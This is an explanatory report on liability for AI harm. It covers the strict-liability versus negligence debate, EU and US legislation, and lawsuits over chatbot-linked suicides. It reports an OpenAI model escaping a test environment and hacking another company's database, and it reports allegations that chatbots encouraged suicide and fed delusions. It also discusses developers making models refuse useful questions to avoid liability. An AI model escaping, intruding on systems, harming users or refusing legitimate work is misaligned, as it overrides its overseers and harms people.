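The same team later studied a federal programme with a proper lottery, covering 13,251 of the country's more hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. The effect was smaller, according to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research. Serious injuries fell by about 4% at the inspected workplaces, or 0.8 injuries per inspection over four years, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. But about a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected within the next three years anyway,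 which would have made the programme look less effective than it was.

The published article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries, a 9% reduction, over five years. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so it spent between roughly $1,400 and $4,250 for each serious injury prevented, depending on which estimate is right and not counting what employers spent on improvements. Even the higher figure looks like good value.

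Other regulators have had mixed results. Polinsky and Shavell cite one estimate that new car-safety rules saved as many as 9,200 lives between 1975 and 1978. They also cite work by the economist Kip Viscusi suggesting that the Consumer Product Safety Commission's rules had little effect.

Workplace inspectors can check familiar hazards against established rules, but an inspector visiting an AI developer today would have a much less settled idea of what to look for.

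Choosing which companies to inspect may be less of a problem for AI. Johnson and colleagues calculated that the federal programme could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where inspections would help most. Predicting which workplaces those are requires injury records from thousands of them. No such records exist for frontier AI, but a regulator wouldn't need them if it inspected every frontier developer.

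### Does liability stop useful inventions?

Liability can encourage companies to invent safer products, but it may also discourage useful work. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Higher liability costs were associated with more research spending relative to company size at low and moderate levels, but with less at very high levels. The paper estimates that liability raised this ratio by 15% for the average company in the sample. However, it compares companies at one time, so the association may arise because inventive companies make riskier products and therefore face higher liability costs.

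Medical malpractice law offers a better test, because states changed it at different times. Galasso and Luo's earlier research, summarized in their 2019 paper *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found that patenting of medical devices fell significantly when states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. The likely reason is that doctors who worry less about lawsuits have less reason to use devices that prevent injuries. Fear of lawsuits can also lead to defensive medicine, the wasteful tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to protect themselves. Helland and Tabarrok cite research by Kessler and McClellan showing that liability substantially increases this practice.

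The 2019 paper also examines a case in which liability suppressed invention. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. DuPont and other large suppliers began to withdraw from the entire implant market, including unrelated devices such as heart valves.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants, excluding the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits, with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. It declined more among American firms than among foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated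 that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they did not estimate how many injuries those devices might have caused.

They suggest that the same could happen in AI, where large companies supply a general-purpose input to many small ones. A frontier developer that could be sued for every failed medical start-up might stop selling its model for medical use. But the Kepone case shows that a rule protecting the supplier can leave victims with only a penniless company to sue. DuPont is also an imperfect comparison for a frontier developer. It sold a raw material and did not help design the implants, whereas the way a developer trains its model largely determines how the model behaves in a customer's product. The developer can therefore often reduce the risk itself, which makes a complete exemption harder to justify.

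Lawsuits aimed directly at manufacturers seem to do less damage to innovation. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) tracks 45 leading medical-device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was fighting a major set of lawsuits, its chance of applying to market a new device of the same type fell by about 40%. The decline did not spread to other types of device, and new product introductions recovered soon after the litigation ended. The firms' patenting did not slow, and devices introduced during or after the lawsuits were less likely to be involved in reported deaths and injuries.

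A flawed technology might both attract lawsuits and discourage new products, which would make the lawsuits look more harmful than they were. To check for this, Galasso and Luo used the fact that the Food and Drug Administration kept some injury reports in an undisclosed database for two decades. Whether reports were public strongly affected how likely lawsuits were, and estimates based on this difference confirmed the fall in new products. The check also suggests that whether regulators publish incident reports, such as those California and New York now require from frontier developers, could affect how often developers are sued. However, the sample contains only large firms, so it can't show whether a start-up would survive the same litigation.

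### Few companies and short product lives

AI will be harder to study than any of these industries. Helland and Tabarrok used more than 360,000 aircraft-years of data, and the federal inspection study covered thousands of workplaces. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so one company's good or bad luck could outweigh the effect of a law in the data.

Comparing states would not help much either. A developer usually offers the same model nationwide, so if a strict law in one state made the model safer, people in every state would benefit. A researcher comparing injuries between states might then find no difference and wrongly conclude that the law had failed.

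AI also changes faster than courts can rule on it. The device lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Small aircraft stay in use much longer than that, and the average one in Helland and Tabarrok's study was over 24 years old, but a developer may replace a chatbot several times before a court rules on the original. The ruling can still affect later versions if it concerns a continuing practice, such as failing to check users' ages, but it will be less useful if it concerns a fault that only the old model had.

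The percentages are least informative about catastrophes. Plane crashes, chemical spills and workplace injuries happen often enough that researchers can count them and detect a 10% decline. Nobody can measure in the same way whether a law has reduced the chance of an AI disaster from 1% to 0.2%, because there would probably be no disaster under either law.

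## Should AI developers pay for all the harm they cause, or only for carelessness?

The chemical-spill data are inconclusive about whether strict liability makes companies safer than negligence does, and nobody has comparable data for AI. The debate over which standard AI developers should face is therefore mostly about incentives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, favours strict liability. Ramakrishnan favours negligence, with two changes. Both would make a careless developer pay, but they disagree about whether a developer should pay for harm that happens despite reasonable care.

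### How each rule would treat a general-purpose model

Negligence has the widest reach. A jury can consider anything the developer did, including how it trained, tested, stored, released and monitored the model, even if the developer never sold it. But victims have to prove that the developer was careless.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities removes that burden, but most of what a general-purpose model does, such as writing emails, is harmless. Supporters could limit the rule to particular capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. Carrying out a cyberattack on a power grid presumably counts as abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear whether finding flaws in complicated code does, or finding them in simple code. Ramakrishnan argues that the only sensible way to decide is to weigh the risk each capability adds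 against the reasons for releasing it, which juries in negligence cases already do.

The category of abnormally dangerous AI activities may also shrink. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, an activity in common use can't be abnormally dangerous. Few organisations can build a frontier model today, but models with dangerous skills are likely to spread.

Under product liability, most claims about a model would concern its design. Courts have two main tests for a design defect. Under the first, which is close to negligence, the jury weighs the design's risks against its benefits and considers whether a safer alternative was feasible. Under the second, stricter test, a product is defective if it is less safe than consumers expect.

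Both tests fit AI imperfectly. An automated training process sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so nobody designs them. If the developer's mistake was testing too little, asking a jury about alternative designs is an indirect way to establish that. The consumer test can also fail victims who aren't consumers. After the Oklahoma City bombing, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the maker of the fertiliser because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the product was less safe than a farmer would expect.

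A vicarious-liability rule would treat the model like an employee. The developer would pay whenever the model did something that would be a tort if a person had done it. This works well for clear wrongs such as fraud, but less well when the company was careless but the model was not. Suppose a user tells one of a company's chatbots about suicidal thoughts. A week later, the user asks another of its chatbots how tall the nearby buildings are, and it answers. The second chatbot had no record of the first conversation, so its answer may have been reasonable. If so, the company would not be liable under this rule, even though it could have linked the two conversations.

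Employers are also liable only for people working on their behalf, and a model that a stranger has downloaded is no longer working on its developer's behalf in any ordinary sense.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil expects strict liability to be easier to apply than negligence in such a technical field, because a court would not have to decide how much care was reasonable. A victim would still have to prove that the model caused the injury, which may be the hardest part of the case when several companies offer similar models.

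Weil's second argument is that strict liability gives developers more reason to invent new precautions. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, so following today's best practice may not be enough. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million on research with a 50% chance of finding a safeguard that would prevent $30 million of harm. Under strict liability, the research saves the developer $15 million in expected damages, so it is worth doing. Under negligence, a developer that already follows good practice owes no damages, so the research saves it nothing. Finding the safeguard could even add to its costs, because courts might then expect it to use the safeguard.

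This is probably the best argument for strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues, whom Weil was answering, accept that negligence doesn't provide the same incentive. The argument is weaker the more developers would spend on such research anyway, to please customers or protect their reputations. It is also weaker for the largest disasters, because a developer can't lose more than it owns.

The usual objection to strict liability is that it would discourage useful work. Weil replies that it makes developers give up only activities whose risks exceed their benefits. Where AI benefits people who don't pay for it, governments can reward developers directly with grants, tax credits or prizes. Weil thinks that letting developers avoid paying for some of the harm they cause is a poorly targeted subsidy.

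### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks this reply overlooks the many small decisions developers make about what a model will do. For example, a chatbot might answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Suppose this feature earns the developer $10 million and gives the public another $40 million in benefits that nobody pays for, but causes $20 million of harm even when the developer is careful. Society gains a net $30 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million by offering the feature, so it would make the chatbot refuse such questions. Under negligence, it would keep the feature.

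A subsidy could change the developer's mind, but only if the money depended on keeping this feature. The developer could accept a general research grant of $15 million and still make the chatbot refuse. Governments would need to know which features to subsidize and by how much, and Ramakrishnan doubts that they could administer such a scheme. A court deciding what rule to apply now can't assume that governments will create one.

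Suppose the feature causes $60 million of harm instead. It then does more harm than good, and strict liability would lead the developer to drop it. One of the main disputes is whether negligence would do the same. In a 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan criticises, Weil argues that negligence covers failures to take precautions but not the decision to undertake a dangerous activity at all. On this view, the victim has no negligence claim if no known precaution would have prevented the harm.

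Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court said in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. A jury might well decide that a developer should not have released a model whose dangerous behaviour it could not predict or prevent.

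This is a good answer to the claim that negligence can't cover such decisions. But it loses some of the simplicity that makes negligence workable, because judging an entire release means estimating all its risks and benefits, which is much harder than deciding whether a developer should have run a particular test.

The two also disagree about causation. A victim who proves that the developer skipped a safety test must normally also prove that the test would have prevented the injury. Weil argues that this may be difficult with AI because models are so opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor fell overboard and the ship's captain made no attempt to rescue him. The crew had last seen the sailor more than five hours earlier, and nobody could show that a search would have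 saved him, but the court ordered the defendant to pay full damages. It is uncertain how far courts would extend this leniency to AI, so a victim deciding whether to sue can't count on it.

Negligence has a clearer advantage over product liability when nobody has bought the model. Product liability generally doesn't apply without a commercial sale or distribution, but a victim could still sue for negligence. This could matter if an employee stole the weights from a poorly guarded server, or if a spy at an outside testing firm took a copy the developer had shared. It could also matter if a developer posted a model online for free, with no commercial motive, or used an unreleased model internally, as OpenAI was doing in 2026 when one escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database.

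Courts could extend product liability to cover free releases. But everyone in a product's chain of distribution is normally liable for its defects, so a hobbyist who put a free model into an app might be liable too.

These gaps, which Weil has also pointed out, are a reason not to rely on product liability alone. They don't count against strict liability for dangerous activities, which doesn't require a sale.

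### When a criminal misuses the model

Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability is strongest when someone other than the developer misuses a model. For example, a model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. The developer helped to cause the theft, but few people would think it should pay merely because its model taught well. It would have to pay under a rule that made developers liable for all misuse.

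Under negligence, judges can limit liability for misuse in advance by ruling that a type of defendant owes no duty. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check whether their customers hold valid driving licences. When the danger is severe and foreseeable, judges may find that there is a duty. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and killing people with it.

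AI developers fall somewhere between the car dealer and the anthrax laboratory, depending on what their models can do. Some people in the industry think developers of general-purpose models should owe nothing for misuse. Ramakrishnan calls this indefensible but doesn't say exactly how far their liability should go. A negligence rule lets courts find a sensible limit, but developers and victims may wait years to learn what it is.

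The choice of standard matters a lot when a customer uses a released model to build a computer worm. Suppose the worm does $40 million of damage, which the developer can afford to pay. The model's skill at finding flaws in code helped the attacker, but it also helps security teams find and fix those flaws.

| What the developer did | Result under negligence | Result under strict liability for misuse |
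|---|---|---|
| Skipped identity checks that its competitors use | It pays if the owners of the damaged machines prove that this was careless and that checks would probably have stopped the attacker | It pays |
| Took every precaution a court considers reasonable | It pays nothing | It pays |

In both rows, the owners must first show that the attacker used this model and needed it. The standards differ in the second row. Under negligence, the owners bear a $40 million loss they did nothing to cause, unless they can recover it from the attacker or an insurer. Under strict liability, the developer bears it.

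The careful developer could respond to strict liability by inventing a better way to recognise attackers, as Weil hopes. It could also make the model refuse to look for flaws in anyone's code, as Ramakrishnan fears. Security teams would then lose a useful tool, while attackers might switch to another model. The more likely response depends on the cost of better detection and how much the developer earns from the feature. Neither Weil nor Ramakrishnan has figures for either amount.

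Strict liability could also affect how developers release their models. Usage records may show who did what when attackers reach a model through the developer's own servers, but if attackers download an openly released model, the owners may never learn which model they used. A developer that would have to pay for any misuse traced to its model has a reason to choose the less traceable release, even if it is more dangerous. Developers have the same incentive under negligence, but a court can then hold the riskier choice against them.

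### Two proposed changes to negligence

Ramakrishnan accepts that under current negligence law, some people who deserve compensation would not get it because the developer owed them no relevant duty. Examples include a consumer defrauded by an AI sales agent and a child distressed by a chatbot's sexual conversation.

The first change would widen the duty of care. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release models whose behavior would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. The defrauded consumer could then sue if the developer had failed to test the sales agent properly.

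A general duty to avoid causing emotional distress or financial loss would be simpler, but Ramakrishnan thinks it would go too far. When OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in 2025, some users described feelings close to grief, and a general duty might have let them sue.

The narrower duty has some precedent. In 2023 New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who defrauded an outsider, because the bank knew or should have known that the employee was likely to commit fraud. An AI developer is more closely connected to its model's behaviour than an employer is to an employee's, because the developer created the model.

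The second change, a malfunction doctrine, would alter what evidence a plaintiff needs to get a case to a jury. Normally the plaintiff must produce evidence that the developer was careless. Under the malfunction doctrine, evidence that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way would be enough. If a chatbot had urged a user to commit suicide, the family could get the case to a jury without showing which test or safeguard the developer had neglected. The jury could find the developer careless but wouldn't have to, and the family would still need to prove that the chatbot's behaviour caused the death.

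Negligence law already has a similar rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for accidents that don't usually happen without carelessness. A stronger version of the malfunction doctrine would make the developer prove it had been careful.

Courts would need to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests counting behaviour that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, or that violates a clear safety expectation of users or other people. This definition would probably exclude a plausible but mistaken medical diagnosis. It would probably also exclude giving the heights of nearby bridges to a user who had truthfully claimed to be a lawyer researching chatbots and suicide. In those cases, the victim would still need evidence that the developer had been careless.

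The doctrine would save victims money and might encourage more of them to sue. It would also help them when they can't find an expert witness. Many people with the necessary knowledge have worked for AI companies, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models.

With this change, negligence would come close to strict liability when a model misbehaves badly, and Ramakrishnan is open to strict product liability for such cases. That leaves the two sides disagreeing mainly about useful capabilities that criminals misuse, reasonable answers that turn out to be wrong, and dangers that no known precaution could have removed.

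### Europe's choice

The European Union has chosen strict liability for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Victims must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive makes this easier in several ways. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't. They must also presume a defect when an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. This resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. But the European presumption stands unless the company rebuts it, while an American jury could decline to find carelessness even if the company offered no rebuttal. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult,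 a victim may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

The directive also avoids the problem in the fertiliser case, because its test isn't confined to the buyer's expectations. It defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that "a person" is entitled to expect.

It still has some of the gaps that Ramakrishnan identifies. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for work, so a business whose machines the worm destroyed would need another legal basis. Companies can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Weil wants strict liability to give companies an incentive to look for unknown dangers, and the defence weakens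 that incentive where it applies.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely.

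*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes both measures as responses to the difficulty victims face in gathering evidence about AI. The EU kept only one of them, which made proof easier for product claims but left fault-based claims to the differing laws of its member states. Victims would probably need fault-based claims after a theft of model weights or an accident during internal use. Ramakrishnan's priorities are almost the reverse of the EU's.

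### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a similar proposal in the United States, the AI LEAD Act. It would let people sue AI developers under federal product-liability law, so plaintiffs would no longer depend on each state's view of whether software is a product.

The bill combines several standards, as Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. A plaintiff could argue that a safer design was available or that the developer failed to warn adequately, and both claims are close to negligence. For unreasonably dangerous defects, the developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care". Under the bill's version of the malfunction doctrine, a jury could infer a design defect without proof of a specific flaw if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and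 did not result solely from something else.

A company that uses an AI system could face the same liability as the developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. It could also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Developers could not use contracts to waive users' rights, and states could pass stronger protections.

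Because the bill is based on product liability, it would do little for people harmed by stolen weights or internal accidents. Its strict-liability provision also exempts harm caused by a substantial modification of the system, which could protect a developer when someone removes the safeguards from an openly released model.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the White House has called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI, and Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of the Republican Party.

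In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

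## What have lawsuits over chatbot harm achieved so far?

The bills before Congress would make it easier to sue AI developers, but families have been suing them under existing law since 2024. These suits, most of which concern suicides, are the main practical test of liability for everyday AI harm. They have produced one important preliminary ruling and some confidential settlements, and several companies have changed their chatbots while being sued. None of the death cases was known to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

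### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother told a Senate subcommittee that one chatbot had posed as a romantic partner and as a licensed psychotherapist (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). On his last night, he asked what it would say if he could "come home" to it right away, and it asked him to.

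In October 2024 Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the technology originated. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would make a valid claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed.

The companies had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output because users have a right to receive it. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could invoke its users' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech, as the Free Speech Center reported.

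She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about the ideas in its output. She also let the negligence claim proceed, because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She dismissed a claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia. She found that their conduct was not outrageous enough and that any such conduct was aimed at Sewell, not at his mother.

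In the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman harshly criticizes the ruling. He thinks that strings of words are obviously speech, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing its content. The second objection is serious. A missing age check is a feature of the app, but it mattered to Sewell because of what the chatbots wrote once he was using it.

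Goldman also argued that the First Amendment forbids governments to require age checks online, so an app can't be defective for lacking them. A month after the ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. That decision weakens Goldman's argument but doesn't settle the question for chatbots.

The claims against Google may matter most to frontier developers. Conway allowed Garcia to argue that Google had supplied a component of a defective product and knowingly helped distribute the product. Goldman worries that any company whose model runs inside someone else's app could now face strict liability, and might stop letting others build on its models. DuPont's retreat from the implant market is a precedent. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) suggests that suppliers might instead use contracts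 to restrict risky uses and make their customers cover the cost of lawsuits.

In July 2025 the court refused to allow an early appeal. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence and no higher court reviewed the ruling, which other courts are free to reject.

The settlement also limited what the public could learn. When Garcia testified, her lawyers had seen her son's final messages, but she had not been allowed to because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

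### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT in September 2024, partly as a study aid, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him to harm himself and given him instructions for doing so.

The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. That standard is the stricter of the two tests for a design defect. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the complaint, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

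More suits followed in November 2025, and the plaintiffs in seven of them asked for a single judge to manage their cases together with Raine. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of these first eight cases concerned deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Four of the suits allege that OpenAI violated a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Such a violation would itself be evidence of negligence.

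Matthew Raine, Adam's father, opposed the request, while OpenAI supported it. The San Francisco Superior Court's coordination order (2026) granted it in February and paused all the cases, by then twelve, until they had a new judge. Handling similar cases together saves work and avoids contradictory rulings, but the Raines, who had sued first, had to wait for the others. In August 2026, a year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported.

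By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). There was still no known trial date.

One of the main disputes is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI calls it, a "software-based service". National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that courts have split over the same question for social media. One California judge found Facebook "more akin to a service", while a federal judge in the state examined each challenged feature separately. If OpenAI wins this point, the families would lose their strict-liability claims but could still sue for negligence.

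The newer suits go well beyond teenage suicide, and several test the gaps in tort law that scholars had identified:

- **Harm to someone else.** Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. Both estates sued, hers in state court and his in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the son's case, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported.
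- **Crimes by users.** A suit in Florida alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI replies that it could not have known about the plan and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.
- **Bad advice.** The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports.
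- **Psychological injury.** Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued in October 2026, say that months of conversations with ChatGPT made them psychotic. Both are recovering. Negligence law has traditionally been less generous to people whose injuries are purely emotional.

Hill and Works filed on 14 October, as did two other plaintiffs in the same court. One of the other two suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental illness, and that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. On 13 October, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

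Causation will probably be the hardest thing to prove in the suicide cases. According to the plaintiffs' petition for coordination, ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. The national suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 9,500 people in a group this large would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on them.

A user's death is weak evidence that a chatbot caused it, so families who sue rely on transcripts. But a transcript can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation, though they recognise exceptions.

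### What states can ask for

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026), the 83-page complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. British Columbia sued in September.

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they share outside lawyers and that large parts of the complaints are identical. The complaints mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe despite knowing of serious dangers. According to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI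 answered that no system can be perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers.

A deception claim concerns OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT, whereas a family's claim usually depends on ChatGPT's responses to a user. The states can therefore avoid much of the argument over whether a chatbot is a product and whether its output is protected speech. They also generally don't have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death.

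They can also demand civil penalties, which don't depend on anyone's losses. If a statute allowed up to $10,000 per violation and a court counted each of 100,000 misled users as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion, even if nobody could prove an injury. Most of that money would go to the state, so families would still need their own suits to be compensated.

Both states and private plaintiffs can ask a judge to order changes to a product. A state is better placed because it represents the whole public, and it has less reason to drop the demand in return for a large payment. Terms of service that require users to take disputes to private arbitration usually don't bind the state either.

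Some of the demands look more like regulation than consumer protection. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A judge hearing a deception case would be poorly equipped to supervise either activity, and consumer-protection law probably does not extend to them.

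The states suing OpenAI have a recent success to build on. Meta agreed in August to settle claims over children's safety on social media for $18 billion, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that consumer-protection claims had won only $942 million from Meta, but it may be counting different cases. It also says that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Their October group is much smaller, and all but one of its members are Republicans.

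### Laws that let users sue

Some states have written rules specifically for chatbots. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion" chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

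Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an order to stop it, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. This makes it worthwhile to sue over harms that would otherwise be too small. The statute requires a procedure, so the plaintiff doesn't have to persuade a court that a careful company would have had one. OpenAI could still dispute whether a general-purpose assistant counts as a companion.

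New York has a similar law, but it gives users no new right to compensation. The state's attorney general enforces it and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

### How quickly, and for how much?

Garcia settled about 23 months after Sewell's death. That is fast compared with the medical-device lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, but only a settlement made that speed possible. The Raines' case still had no known trial date about 20 months after Adam's death. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the coordinated cases.

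Courts can move much faster when a plaintiff asks them to prevent harm. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Four days later a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued, so the order mainly kept it suspended. Victims can also seek this kind of order only if they know about the danger in advance.

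Nobody outside the negotiations knows how much Character.AI and Google paid to settle. A grieving family may prefer secrecy, but it makes the payment less of a deterrent to other developers, who can't tell how much a similar death would cost them.

### Did the suits make chatbots safer?

Companies have introduced several protections since the first suits, but other pressures were growing at the same time.

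| Change | Date | Other events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT reminds users to take breaks | August 2025 | The Raines sued about three weeks later |
| ChatGPT gets parental controls | September 2025 | The Raines had sued in August; a federal inquiry and a Senate hearing took place in September |
| Character.AI bars under-18s from open-ended chats | November 2025 | Garcia had won the May ruling; California's chatbot law was signed in October |
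| OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Florida had sued in June; Meta settled in August |

The parental controls are the change most likely to have been caused by a lawsuit. OpenAI announced them on the day the Raines sued and released them about a month later. But it may already have been working on them, and it had added another protection, break reminders, before the suit.

It is harder to tell whether lawsuits led to Character.AI's age limit. The company had fought Garcia's suit for a year without imposing one, and when it announced the limit in October 2025, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. But a company has good reason not to credit a lawsuit it is still contesting.

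But these pressures were linked to the suits. Garcia's case brought her son's death to national attention, and in her Senate testimony she asked for age checks, safety testing and crisis procedures. The lawsuits may therefore have had much of their effect through journalists and legislators. Comparing dates can't separate this effect from that of the threat of damages.

There is even less evidence about whether the changes prevent deaths. Three of the five people who died in the first group of OpenAI cases were adults, whom age limits and parental controls would not have protected. Mathias Habib died about seven months after OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT. His father told reporters that the family had not been worried about the technology, and parents who aren't worried are unlikely to turn the controls on. One death is not enough to judge how well a safeguard works in general,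 and nobody has published a comparison that would make this possible.

### When the defendant runs out of money

Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the service will keep running and the buyer will not receive the accounts and data of under-18s.

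This is the judgment-proof problem on a small scale. Suppose ten families each won $10 million from the company. The $32 million sale price would cover less than a third of the total, even with no other creditors. Bankruptcy costs and any lenders with a claim on specific assets would be paid before the families. The company may have other assets, but the sale price suggests that a few successful claims could exhaust them.

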